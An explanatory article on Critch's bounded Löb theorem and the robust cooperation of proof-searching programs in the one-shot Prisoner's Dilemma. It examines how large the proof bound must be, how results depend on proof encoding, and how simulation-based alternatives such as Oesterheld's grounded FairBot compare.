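# Is Critch's bounded Löbian cooperation practical? Objections from proof length and encoding

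## What did Critch prove about programs that cooperate by proof?

Bounded Löbian cooperation is a result in mathematical logic that bears on game theory. It concerns computer programs that play a game once, after each has received the other's source code, and that choose their moves by searching for proofs about each other. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, circulated the result in 2016 and published it in 2019. He gave conditions under which two such programs, each limited to searching proofs up to a fixed length, cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts that both will refuse. The result is named after the logician Martin Löb, and its proof relies mainly on his 1955 theorem about provability.

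The game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation by punishing defection in later rounds, but they can't do this in a one-shot game.

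In a source-code game (the literature says "open-source game"), each player submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium, but Tennenholtz found a better one. In it, both players submit a program that compares its own text with the opponent's, cooperates if the two match and defects if they don't. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the texts no longer match and the opponent's program defects.

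Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the same program back to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s, and call it CliqueBot. They object that it checks for an exact text match, so adding one blank space to one of the copies makes the two programs defect against each other, even though they still do the same thing. The players would have to agree beforehand on every character of the text, and a population of such programs would be in "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

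### FairBot_k against itself

A more tolerant program would care about what its opponent does and ignore how someone happened to write it. FairBot_k is such a program:

```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    go through every string of at most k characters
    if one of them is a proof that opponent(FairBot_k) = C, return C
    otherwise return D
```

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers), so a machine can check each step. The search always ends because there are only finitely many strings of at most k characters, where k is the proof bound. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the same program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

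Critch's warm-up case matches FairBot_k with an opponent that cooperates with everybody. With k = 5, no proof of anything interesting fits, so FairBot_k defects. Once k is large enough for the short proof that the opponent cooperates, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates too.

Now suppose FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, with k very large. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. The programs are deterministic and they halt, so only one outcome is possible, although two seem consistent at first sight. Either a proof exists and both cooperate, or none exists and both defect.

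Most people use an infinite regress argument to predict what two copies of FairBot_k will do against each other. They reason that a proof that FairBot_k cooperates would have to show that FairBot_k finds a proof that FairBot_k cooperates, which would have to show that FairBot_k finds a proof, and so on. Since a text of k characters can't contain an endless chain, they conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, giving them about five minutes to discuss the question in small groups, and around 95% predicted defection.

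For large k, the programs cooperate. The regress argument assumes that a proof about FairBot_k must retrace FairBot_k's search step by step, but Löb's theorem shows that this isn't necessary.

Write □p for the statement, made inside a proof system, that p has a proof in that system. Arithmetic can express such statements because one can number formulas and proofs (a Gödel encoding), after which a claim about proofs is a claim about numbers. Löb's theorem is then short:

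> If a system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □p → p only for statements p that it also proves, even though □p → p means only that p is true if the system proves it. When p is a contradiction, □p → p amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, which gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

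The proof uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, built by Gödel's methods, that the system can prove equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then p". If Ψ has a proof, the system can verify that proof, which supplies the "if" part of Ψ, and so it can also prove p. This gives □Ψ → □p. Together with the hypothesis □p → p, this yields □Ψ → p, which is equivalent to Ψ. The system has now proved Ψ without assuming that Ψ has a proof. It can verify this proof as well, and p follows. The argument takes only a few lines and never unrolls the self-reference.

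Let □_k p mean that p has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k. FairBot_k checks every string of up to k characters and cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k), so if such a proof exists, p(k) is true. This argument relies only on FairBot_k's source code, so the proof system can carry it out for all k at once and prove □_k p(k) → p(k).

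Löb's theorem in its original form does not quite cover this. It assumes □p → p for proofs of any length, but FairBot_k cooperates only when it finds a proof of at most k characters, so it would miss a longer one. Critch's first theorem extends Löb's theorem to proofs of bounded length.

### The two theorems

The first is the bounded Löb theorem. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows fast enough. ("Fast enough" means faster than ℰ(O(log k)), where ℰ, the proof expansion function, bounds how long a proof must be to verify inside the system that a proof of a given length exists.) Writing ⊢ for "the system proves":

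> If ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), for some number k₁,
> then there exists a k̂ such that ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

For FairBot_k, we take f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The hypothesis is the self-fulfilling property above, and the conclusion is that FairBot_k cooperates with itself for every k above the threshold k̂. Since FairBot_k cooperates only if it has found a proof, a proof of at most k characters exists for each such k. The threshold is chosen after the formula p is fixed, so it can depend on p, and the theorem gives no result for k below it.

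In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the case f(k) = k and that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. The mathematics is therefore not in doubt, at least for the concrete proof system they chose.

The theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. CupodBot, the reverse of FairBot_k, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues show that for large k two CupodBots defect against each other, because their defection is self-fulfilling in the same way as FairBot_k's cooperation. CupodBot therefore does worse against its own copy than FairBot_k does, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and FairBot_k defects by default.

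Two identical copies with the same k would be only a modest improvement on Tennenholtz's program. Critch's second theorem, on robust cooperation, drops both restrictions. It applies to programs that are G-fair. Let A_k be a program with proof bound k, let ℓ be the length of its opponent's code, and let G be an increasing function. Then A_k is G-fair if it meets this condition against every opponent:

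> If □_(k+G(ℓ)) (the opponent cooperates with A_k), then A_k cooperates with the opponent.

The definition includes the allowance G(ℓ) because a proof about a program has to mention the program, so a longer program makes for a longer proof. FairBot_k becomes G-fair if it searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters instead of k. A G-fair program must cooperate when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, but it may also cooperate in other cases, so a program that always cooperates is trivially G-fair.

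The theorem, provided that G grows fast enough relative to ℰ, is this:

> For any two G-fair programs A and B, there exists an r such that for all m, n > r, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other.

The two programs may have different authors, different code and different proof bounds m and n. The cooperation is robust in this sense, which is a large advance on requiring the programs' texts to match. But r depends on the pair of programs. The theorem does not give one bound that works against every G-fair opponent, so a designer who fixes m today has no guarantee that it will be large enough for a program someone writes tomorrow.

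FairBot_k is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it and so never gets the payoff of 0. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, states this as never receiving (Cooperate, Defect) as player 1. If FairBot_k cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the opponent does cooperate. This argument doesn't depend on proof length, so it needs no threshold on k and holds at k = 5 as well as at k = 10¹².

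If the proof bound is too small, FairBot_k therefore loses only the gains from cooperation. Against its own copy, it gets 1, as ordinary players would, instead of the 2 it gets above the threshold. Two FairBot_k's above the threshold also form a program equilibrium because FairBot_k is unexploitable. The only payoff higher than 2 is the 3 from defecting against a cooperator, and no program can get that against FairBot_k.

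### What was new in 2016

Barasz and colleagues had earlier studied a version of FairBot with no limit on proof length, which cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates. They showed, without assuming identical copies, that it cooperates with itself, using an argument they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the reverse. The code gives □A → B and □B → A, hence □(A and B) → (A and B), and A and B both follow by Löb's theorem. No computer can run such a program, because when no proof exists, the search never ends and the program never defects. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) notes that some readers had objected to these infinitary methods and doubted that all the results would hold in finite computations.

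Barasz and colleagues wrote that versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs "are well-known among logicians", and that a FairBot with a large enough limit on proof length would behave like the unlimited one. They did not work out the details. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch says that several people had told him the same, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and had grown a little suspicious, since a result can be hard to write up because it is false. The nearest earlier work was Pavel Pudlák's, on how long a system's proofs must be to show that it has no short contradiction. Critch explains that it did not quite apply because the programs often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Otherwise, he says, he could probably have cited Pudlák and finished quickly. He dealt with this by making the length limit k a variable inside the formula p(k), which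 is why his titles include the word "parametric".

The two versions of the paper number their theorems differently. The bounded Löb theorem is Theorem 3 in the 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and Theorem 4.2 in the 2019 article. The robust cooperation result is Theorem 4 in the preprint.

Critch's theorem has two possible practical limits. First, it guarantees that a threshold k̂ exists but doesn't give its size, so cooperation might begin only at proof lengths that no real program could search. Levine (2026) raises this objection in *Math for AI safety*, asking "how large must k be?" Second, the theorem's conditions concern how a proof system writes and encodes its proofs, so a result that holds for a convenient system on paper may fail for the system an actual program uses.

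## How large must the proof bound be?

We find the threshold k̂ by adding up the lengths of several proofs and working out when the total fits within k. The derivation doesn't give a number for k̂, and counting characters at each step shows why. Critch (2016) gives the general form. The version here is for FairBot_k against its own copy, so f(k) = k, and p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k.

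Two steps repeatedly add to the length of the proofs. The first is writing down k. In binary, k takes about log₂ k digits, so once the system has proved something for all k, a proof for a particular k, such as 1,000,000, is longer than the general proof by only some multiple of log k. The second is verifying inside the system that a given proof exists. The proof expansion function ℰ bounds the length this adds. How ℰ grows depends on the proof system, and Critch and colleagues assume that it is a constant multiple of the length of the proof being checked.

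### The derivation, with lengths

The first step is to choose a function g(k) that limits the length of proofs of the self-referring sentence. It must grow faster than every multiple of log k, but checking a proof of g(k) characters must still take far fewer than k characters. If ℰ is linear or any other polynomial, g(k) = (log₂ k)² meets both requirements.

1. Build a sentence ψ(k), a bounded copy of the Ψ in Löb's proof, for which the system can prove, for all k at once, that ψ(k) is equivalent to "□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)". Since k is a variable here, this proof has a fixed length.
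2. Substitute a particular k. The cost is of order log k.
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Joining that proof to the previous line gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), whose length is g(k) plus a term of order log k.
4. The system can also check the supposed proof, which establishes □_g(k) ψ(k). Call the length of this check h(k). Joining it on gives a proof of p(k), of length g(k) + h(k) + c log k for some constant c.
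5. If that total is at most k, FairBot_k's search covers the proof, so FairBot_k cooperates and p(k) is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it has proved that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). But that is equivalent to ψ(k). The system has therefore proved ψ(k) outright, for every large enough k.
6. This proof of ψ(k) again has a fixed length, so its instance at a particular k has a length of order log k. If that is at most g(k), then the supposition in step 3 is true, and p(k) follows.

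The argument uses three inequalities, and each holds only after some bound.

The bound k₁ is part of the theorem's hypothesis and is 0 for FairBot_k. It can be positive for other programs, such as CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Turning a proof that two CIMCICs cooperate into a proof of that implication takes some number c of extra characters. Critch and colleagues therefore set f(k) = k/2, rounded down, which leaves the other half of the search limit for those characters. They fit once k exceeds 2c, so k₁ = 2c, but Critch and colleagues don't give a value for c.

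Past k₂, the total in step 4 fits within f(k). Past k̂, the proof of ψ(k) in step 6 fits within g(k). That proof mentions k₂, so a larger k₂ makes it slightly longer and can raise k̂. The theorem requires only that all three inequalities hold eventually, which they do because log k grows so slowly.

### A threshold without a number

The theorem would hold whether k̂ were 10⁵ or a number with more digits than there are atoms in the universe. If k̂ were that large, every pair of FairBot_k's that anyone could run might defect.

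Critch and colleagues come close to giving a number for the proof bound k. In their exercises, a CupodBot with k = 10 cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the opponent's defection fits into 10 characters. With k = 10⁹ they judge that the proof fits, since a billion characters is around 200,000 pages and a hardworking undergraduate could probably write the proof out by hand. They then ask what two CupodBots do against each other at k = 10¹² and mark the question as difficult. In the theorem that follows, both defect "for k large". They call the proof "fairly short" but don't count its characters, so whether 10¹² is large enough remains open.

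The machine-checked version by Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) does not settle this either, because they do not compute the threshold even for the easy match between FairBot_k and a program that always cooperates. They get the proof that FairBot_k needs from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but gives no limit on its length.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised the more radical worry, a few months after the preprint, that k̂ might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain the ordinary numbers plus extra elements that behave like numbers but are larger than all the ordinary ones. No set of first-order axioms can rule these structures out. If k̂ were one of the extra elements, no program with an ordinary k could reach it, and two FairBot_k's would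 need a proof that looks infinitely long from outside the structure.

This worry seems to rest on a misreading of where k̂ comes from. The theorem states that the system proves "for all k > k̂, p(k)" for some ordinary number k̂, and the derivation builds that number from the lengths of actual finite proofs. FairBot_k also checks actual strings rather than working inside a particular structure. The practical part of the objection still stands, because an ordinary number can be far too large to use.

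### What assumed constants suggest

If ℰ is linear, one can take g(k) to be a large enough multiple of log k, and the inequalities behind k₂ and k̂ then reduce to one:

> k ≥ A log₂ k

The constant A combines the lengths of the fixed proofs with the work needed to check them. Nobody has published a value for it, so the figures below use assumed constants and are only illustrative.

| Assumed A | k must exceed about |
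| --- | --- |
| 10³ | 1.4 × 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 4.5 × 10¹³ |

The proof bound k soon outgrows a logarithmic overhead. With A = 10⁶, the overhead at k = 10¹² is about 4 × 10⁷ characters, or 0.004% of the space available. A bound of 10¹² would be too small only if A were above roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁰.

But the table gives k̂ only in terms of A, which is also unknown. In every row k̂ is between 10 and 50 times A, so finding k̂ is nearly the same as finding A, and the shape of the formula doesn't help with that. There are two reasons to expect a large A in a bare system of arithmetic. First, in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about FairBot_k has to spell out what it means for a program to run and for a string to be a proof, using little more than addition, multiplication and "less than".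 Second, the length of a proof includes every formula standing at each step, so a long formula is counted again at every step where it stands.

The table also assumes linear checking. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that the cost in their system is at most a polynomial of degree 16, and (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k is about 3 × 10³², even with every other constant set to 1. The true cost may be much lower, but a correct proof that a threshold exists can still give a figure that is useless in practice.

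### MAIS-01 and the repaired condition

In September 2026, Levine posed the size of the proof bound as an open problem, MAIS-01, the first entry in his public collection of open problems, the Math for AI Safety repository. The general question about Löb's theorem is how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He proposes starting with FairBot_k against its copy, for one specific proof system and coding.

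He also proposes a smaller first computation, which is to program a bounded proof search in a weak system, give it two explicit programs, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs would show whether that k grows polynomially with the length of the programs. These would be the first data on the question, but results for a weak system might not carry over to Peano Arithmetic, and the smallest k that produces cooperation may be well below k̂, where the guarantee of cooperation begins.

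In MAIS-01, Levine asks solvers to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use the "repaired" cooperation argument. He reports that while auditing this problem, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof of the bounded Löb theorem and proposed a repair. He also reports that Critch corrected the hypothesis on July 28, 2026. Levine's paper does not describe the gap, but the term "internal domination" suggests that it involves the inequality behind k₂. One can check directly that the theorem needs a condition there.

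The theorem, as Critch and colleagues stated it in 2022, requires f to grow fast enough, but doesn't require the system to be able to prove that it does. Consider a function f that, given k, searches all strings of at most k characters for a proof of "j ≠ j", for any number j. If it finds none, it returns k. Otherwise, it returns one less than the length of the shortest one.

The system is consistent, so the search never finds anything and f(k) = k for every k, which grows fast enough. But the system can prove, from the definition of f alone, that "k ≠ k" never has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Let p(k) be "k ≠ k". The system can then refute □_f(k) p(k), so it proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, which is the hypothesis of the theorem. The theorem would then imply that the system proves k ≠ k for all large k, which contradicts its consistency.

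The derivation breaks at step 5, where the system must prove that the total length fits within f(k) for all large k. For this f it can't, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The theorem therefore requires the inequality to be provable in the system, not just true.

None of this undermines FairBot_k, because there f(k) is k, and the system can easily prove that k outgrows any multiple of log k. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the FairBot_k case for a specific system and coding, which is most of what Levine's first case requires, but there is still no explicit k̂.

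### Does anyone need the exact number?

The theorem covers every k above k̂, so a designer needs only an upper estimate of k̂, but there isn't one. Overshooting would barely lengthen the program's text, since changing k from 10¹² to 10²⁴ adds only a few characters.

Critch's second theorem allows the two players to use different bounds, m and n. One can prove cooperation in this case by applying the bounded Löb theorem to the statement that the two programs cooperate for all m and n above k. A single proof of that statement then covers every such pair, after a substitution that adds about log m + log n characters. The allowance G(ℓ) covers the opponent's share of these extra characters. Without it, a program limited to proofs of 10⁹ characters could not verify anything about an opponent whose code contains a 10¹⁰-digit number, because the opponent's code alone would not fit into the proof.

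The most useful reply is that k limits the length of a proof, not the work of finding it. Once the system has proved "for all k > k̂, p(k)", the proof for a particular k is that fixed text plus a term of order log k, so raising k a thousandfold barely lengthens the proof the program needs. Critch and colleagues add that the theorem does not depend on the order in which a program examines candidate proofs. If the search happened to begin with the right one, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

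This also means that a designer does not need k̂ in any single case. If somebody writes out a proof of fewer than k characters that two given programs cooperate, then the programs cooperate, even if the general theorem does not guarantee it.

### Shorter proofs

The other way to lower the threshold is to find a shorter argument. Critch and colleagues conjecture that one can prove Löb's theorem without the sentence ψ, with a proof that refers to itself as a whole: this proof is a proof of C, so C is provable, so by assumption C holds. The post *Open technical problem* takes up the same conjecture, with the stated aim of a "much shorter and simpler cartoon guide" to the theorem. Such a proof would make the theorem easier to explain, but the self-reference would still need Gödel's machinery, so the formal proof might be no shorter.

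Payor's lemma, due to James Payor, changes more than the explanation:

> If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

Its proof has no self-referring sentence. If x has a proof, then so does the weaker statement □x → x, and x follows by the hypothesis. The system has therefore proved □x → x. It can verify that proof, which gives □(□x → x), and applying the hypothesis again gives x.

Payor's Lemma does not shorten the proof for FairBot_k, because FairBot_k's code supplies □x → x, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, not of Payor's Lemma. Using the lemma directly requires a different program. Let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k characters that □_j x → x, for some limit j slightly below k. Two such programs cooperate once k is large enough, and the argument is shorter because it needs neither ψ nor the check of length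 h(k). Its remaining length comes from naming k and from a few fixed proofs. The result still holds only for k above some bound, which the lemma does not specify.

The new program is also less safe than FairBot_k. Against an opponent that always defects, x is false, so □_j x → x is true exactly when x has no proof of at most j characters. If the program can prove this implication within k characters, it cooperates with a defector and gets 0.

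## Does the result depend on how proofs are written and encoded?

Every length in the derivation of k̂ is a length in some notation, and the same argument can take a thousand characters in one proof system and a million in another. The bounded Löb theorem therefore comes with conditions on the system. Critch and colleagues list four:

1. The system can represent every computable function.
2. It can write the number k in at most some multiple of log k characters.
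3. It allows a proof to introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
4. It can verify its own proofs at a limited cost. For any proof of n characters, there is a second proof, of at most ℰ(n) characters, that the first is valid.

Peano Arithmetic meets the first condition because it can express claims about what a computation returns. "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is such a claim, and so is "this string is a proof". If the system couldn't express these claims, FairBot_k would have nothing to search for.

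### Short names for numbers and programs

Textbooks usually write the numbers of Peano Arithmetic in unary. The number 3 is SSS0, where S means "the next number after", so k takes k + 1 symbols. With these numerals, FairBot_k defects against everybody. It tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and the sentence stating this must include FairBot_k's source code, which contains k. The sentence is therefore longer than k characters. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so no proof fits within the limit of k characters, even if the opponent always cooperates. Raising k doesn't help, because the sentence grows with it.

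Binary numerals solve this. They use 0, 1, addition and multiplication to build k by repeatedly doubling and adding the next binary digit. Each digit takes at most about ten symbols, so 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, takes fewer than 200 symbols instead of a million.

Programs and proofs also need compact names, because in arithmetic they can be represented only as numbers. Gödel's original encoding multiplies powers of primes, with the first symbol's number as the exponent of 2, the second's as the exponent of 3, and so on. A formula of ten symbols then gets a number of at least 6,469,693,230, the product of the first ten primes. Gödel encoded a proof the same way, with its formulas' numbers as the exponents, so a proof that begins with this formula gets a number with more than six billion binary digits. A verification that wrote this number out would be useless here, but a system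 can often describe a number without writing it out. In his 2019 article, Critch cites two papers on more compact encodings, one by Tarau and one by Tsai, Chang and Chen. Duclaux and colleagues name a program by an expression built from its parts, in which k appears as a binary numeral, so the name's length is of order log k.

Abbreviations shorten proofs when definitions build on each other. If each of 20 definitions mentions the one before it twice, the last one, written out in full, contains the first 524,288 times. Critch and colleagues list abbreviations among the features "key to the proof" of the bounded theorem, but Duclaux and colleagues do without them. The formulas in the derivation depend on k only through numerals, so writing out the definitions may add an enormous amount of text, but that amount doesn't grow with k.

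### How fast may the cost of checking grow?

The condition on ℰ is the most demanding of the four. In the derivation, the system checks a supposed proof whose length is slightly more than a multiple of log k, and the check has to fit within k characters. Since the multiple is unknown, the theorem requires ℰ(c log₂ k) to grow more slowly than k for every constant c. Three possible forms of ℰ give these results:

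| ℰ(n) | ℰ(c log₂ k) | Value at c = 10, k = 10¹² | Slower than k for every c? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100n | 100c log₂ k | 4 × 10⁴ | yes |
| n³ | c³(log₂ k)³ | 6.3 × 10⁷ | yes |
| 2ⁿ | k^c | 10¹²⁰ | no |

With the linear function, the check takes 40,000 of the 10¹² characters available. The cubic function also passes once k is large enough, because k eventually outgrows any fixed power of its logarithm, but a larger c requires a larger k. For c = 1,000, the check fits within k characters only once k reaches about 10¹⁴.

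The exponential function 2^n fails because 2^(c log₂ k) equals k^c, which is never below k when c is 1 or more. Even 2^(n/1000) fails, since c may be 1,000. But 2^√n works, so ℰ can grow faster than any polynomial as long as it grows more slowly than every exponential.

If the condition fails, the programs may still cooperate, but this proof doesn't show that they do. A small change to the program can sometimes make the theorem apply again. Suppose ℰ is exponential, and the program's code contains k but the program searches proofs of up to 2^k characters. Then f(k) = 2^k, which outgrows every k^c, so the theorem applies. The proof still only has to mention k, while the search covers far more than k characters.

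### A linear estimate and a proved bound

Critch estimated in 2016 that ℰ is linear for realistic proof systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed this in 2022, with ℰ(n) = e*n for some constant e*. They reasoned that a computer can check a proof in such a system in time proportional to the proof's length. Roughly, the checker reads each step and confirms that it follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule.

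Linear checking time does not by itself make ℰ linear. ℰ limits the length of a proof, written inside the system, that the check succeeds. If that proof describes the checker's state at each of n steps, and each description takes about n characters, the descriptions alone take about n² characters. Abbreviations could shorten the proof by giving intermediate results short names.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a theorem for one concrete system, Peano Arithmetic with the symbols 0, 1, +, · and <, plus two constants for the actions C and D. A proof in this system is a tree with a set of formulas at each node. Its length is the total number of symbols at all the nodes, plus one for each node, plus the number of symbols in any term used as an example for a "there exists" claim. If some of these symbols were not counted, infinitely many proofs could have a length of at most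 k, and FairBot_k's search might never end.

Their theorem bounds ℰ by a polynomial of degree 16, and more than half of their Lean code goes into proving it. The system can itself prove the bound for all k at once, as the derivation requires. A polynomial bound is enough for bounded Löb because the derivation applies it only to proofs whose length is some power of log k.

For actual values of k, such a high degree could make the check very long. With every constant set to 1, the check at k = 10¹² takes 4 × 10²⁵ characters, forty trillion times the maximum proof length that FairBot_k searches. The check becomes shorter than k characters once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸ (3 × 10³²) if the proof being checked has log₂ k characters, but only above about 2¹⁷² if it has 10 log₂ k.

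These figures illustrate an upper limit and are not estimates of k̂. Duclaux and colleagues needed only a polynomial bound, so they had little reason to look for a smaller degree, and their result is compatible with a linear ℰ.

### The allowance for the opponent's code

The growth of ℰ also determines how demanding G-fairness is, because it sets the allowance G(ℓ) for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters. Critch requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) outgrows ℰ(c log₂ k) for every c. The 2^ℓ appears because a program of ℓ binary characters, read as a number, can be about that large.

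If ℰ is linear, f(k) = (log₂ k)² grows fast enough. The allowance for an opponent of 1,000 characters is then just above six million characters, or around 1,200 pages. If ℰ had degree 16, f would have to outgrow every multiple of (log₂ k)¹⁶. With f(k) = (log₂ k)¹⁷, the allowance for the same opponent is above 6 × 10⁵¹ characters. Doubling the opponent's length multiplies the smaller allowance by 4 and the larger one by 131,072.

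With the larger allowance, a program that decides by exhaustive search would have to search more than 10⁵¹ characters even if its own k were tiny. The robust cooperation theorem would still be true, but no program whose search could be completed in practice would be G-fair in this sense. A better bound on ℰ would therefore be useful even to readers who don't mind leaving k̂ unknown.

### FairBot_k against CupodBot

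In self-play, the encoding affects only how large k has to be. In a match between FairBot_k and CupodBot with the same k, it might affect who defects.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates, so that FairBot_k gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. Symmetry suggests this result but doesn't prove it. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, so they should play opposite actions, and since FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. But Critch and colleagues point out that exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. Suppose the proof system represents the letters by their standard computer codes, 67 for C and 68 for D. A proof may use the fact that 68 is even, and exchanging the two numbers makes that step false. A short proof about one action therefore need not have an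 equally short counterpart about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues designed their system so that the result depends on how proofs are written and encoded. The axiom about the two action constants is that either C is 0 and D is 1, or C is 1 and D is 0. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these constants, and every symbol counts as one toward a proof's length, so exchanging C and D throughout a correct proof gives another correct proof of the same length.

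Programs need names that behave in the same way. An ordinary code number doesn't work, because it contains no constants to swap. Duclaux and colleagues give FairBot_k and CupodBot the same code number, and the order of the two constants in the name determines which program it refers to.

Suppose that FairBot_k finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The mirror image of this proof has the same length and proves that FairBot_k defects against CupodBot. CupodBot is searching for such a proof, so it finds one and defects. But then the system has proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do. The same reasoning shows that CupodBot's search can't succeed either. Both searches fail, so by default FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k.

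The conjecture is therefore true in this system. In a system that treats the two actions differently, soundness alone allows two other outcomes. Both programs cooperate if FairBot_k finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and both defect if CupodBot finds a proof that FairBot_k defects. Either outcome requires a proof of at most k characters that the other program's search fails. It would be surprising if writing the actions as 67 and 68 changed the outcome, but the symmetry argument doesn't exclude it. The argument also depends on equal proof bounds, because the mirror image of FairBot_k is the CupodBot with the same k.

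### Two languages or two proof systems

Critch and colleagues stress that their results do not depend on the programming language. Tennenholtz invented a small language for his programs, whereas arithmetic can describe programs written in any language, so one player could submit a Python program and the other a Lisp program. The choice of language affects the length of a program's description, which can change the value of k̂, but k̂ exists whichever language is used.

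As stated, the theorem covers two programs only if they search for proofs in the same system. If one program accepts only proofs in Peano Arithmetic and the other only proofs in set theory, the second will not accept the first's proofs as written.

This restriction can probably be lifted when the two systems share a core. Suppose that both contain Peano Arithmetic, and that Peano Arithmetic can prove this and can also prove that their formulas for "both programs cooperate" are equivalent. Any proof of mutual cooperation in Peano Arithmetic then has a translation into each system. If the translations are short enough, both programs find them and cooperate. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if it has a short enough proof of mutual cooperation, both programs cooperate, and the bounded Löb theorem applies. Translation makes proofs longer, so the search limits must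 leave room for it. If translation at most triples proof length, one can take f(k) = k/3, rounded down. This raises the threshold, but f still grows fast enough when ℰ is polynomial.

The best reply to the objection from encoding is that every system that meets the conditions has a threshold for k above which FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. For example, the search program that Critch and colleagues print runs through strings of Python's 100 printable characters. Writing the same proofs in bits, at seven bits per character, would make them seven times as long. A FairBot_k that counted bits would need a k about seven times as large to cover the same proofs, but it would still cooperate with its copy above its own threshold.

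The size of the threshold doesn't carry over from one system to another, so Levine begins MAIS-01 by fixing a proof system and an encoding.

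## Can programs find these proofs, and what happens when a search fails?

A program may be unable to find a short proof even when one exists, because it has to pick the proof out from all the other texts of the same length. Critch and colleagues use 100 printable characters, so an exhaustive search has to cover 10²⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 characters. A machine that had checked a billion strings per second since the Big Bang, shortest first, would have covered only those of up to 13 characters. Each extra character in the length limit multiplies the work by 100.

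Oesterheld (2018) had already objected in *Robust program equilibrium* that searching for these proofs could take a prohibitive amount of computation, as Critch and colleagues acknowledge. He proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it.

### Running the opponent

Two programs that simply ran each other would never finish, because each run would start another. Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids this by sometimes cooperating without looking:

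```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When the program plays its own copy, each run either returns C or starts another run and copies its result. This chain of runs ends with probability 1, and since the last run returns C, all the earlier ones do too. With ε = 0.01, a chain contains 100 runs on average, and about one chain in 23,000 has more than 1,000. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements the program in a few lines of Python but lists potentially long run times as a weakness.

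The program also does slightly worse than FairBot_k against an opponent that always defects, because it gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, while FairBot_k always gets 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains proportionally longer. With the payoffs used here, two copies form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. A player who switches to always defecting gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. This averages 1 + 2ε, which exceeds the 2 from mutual cooperation only if ε is above 1/2.

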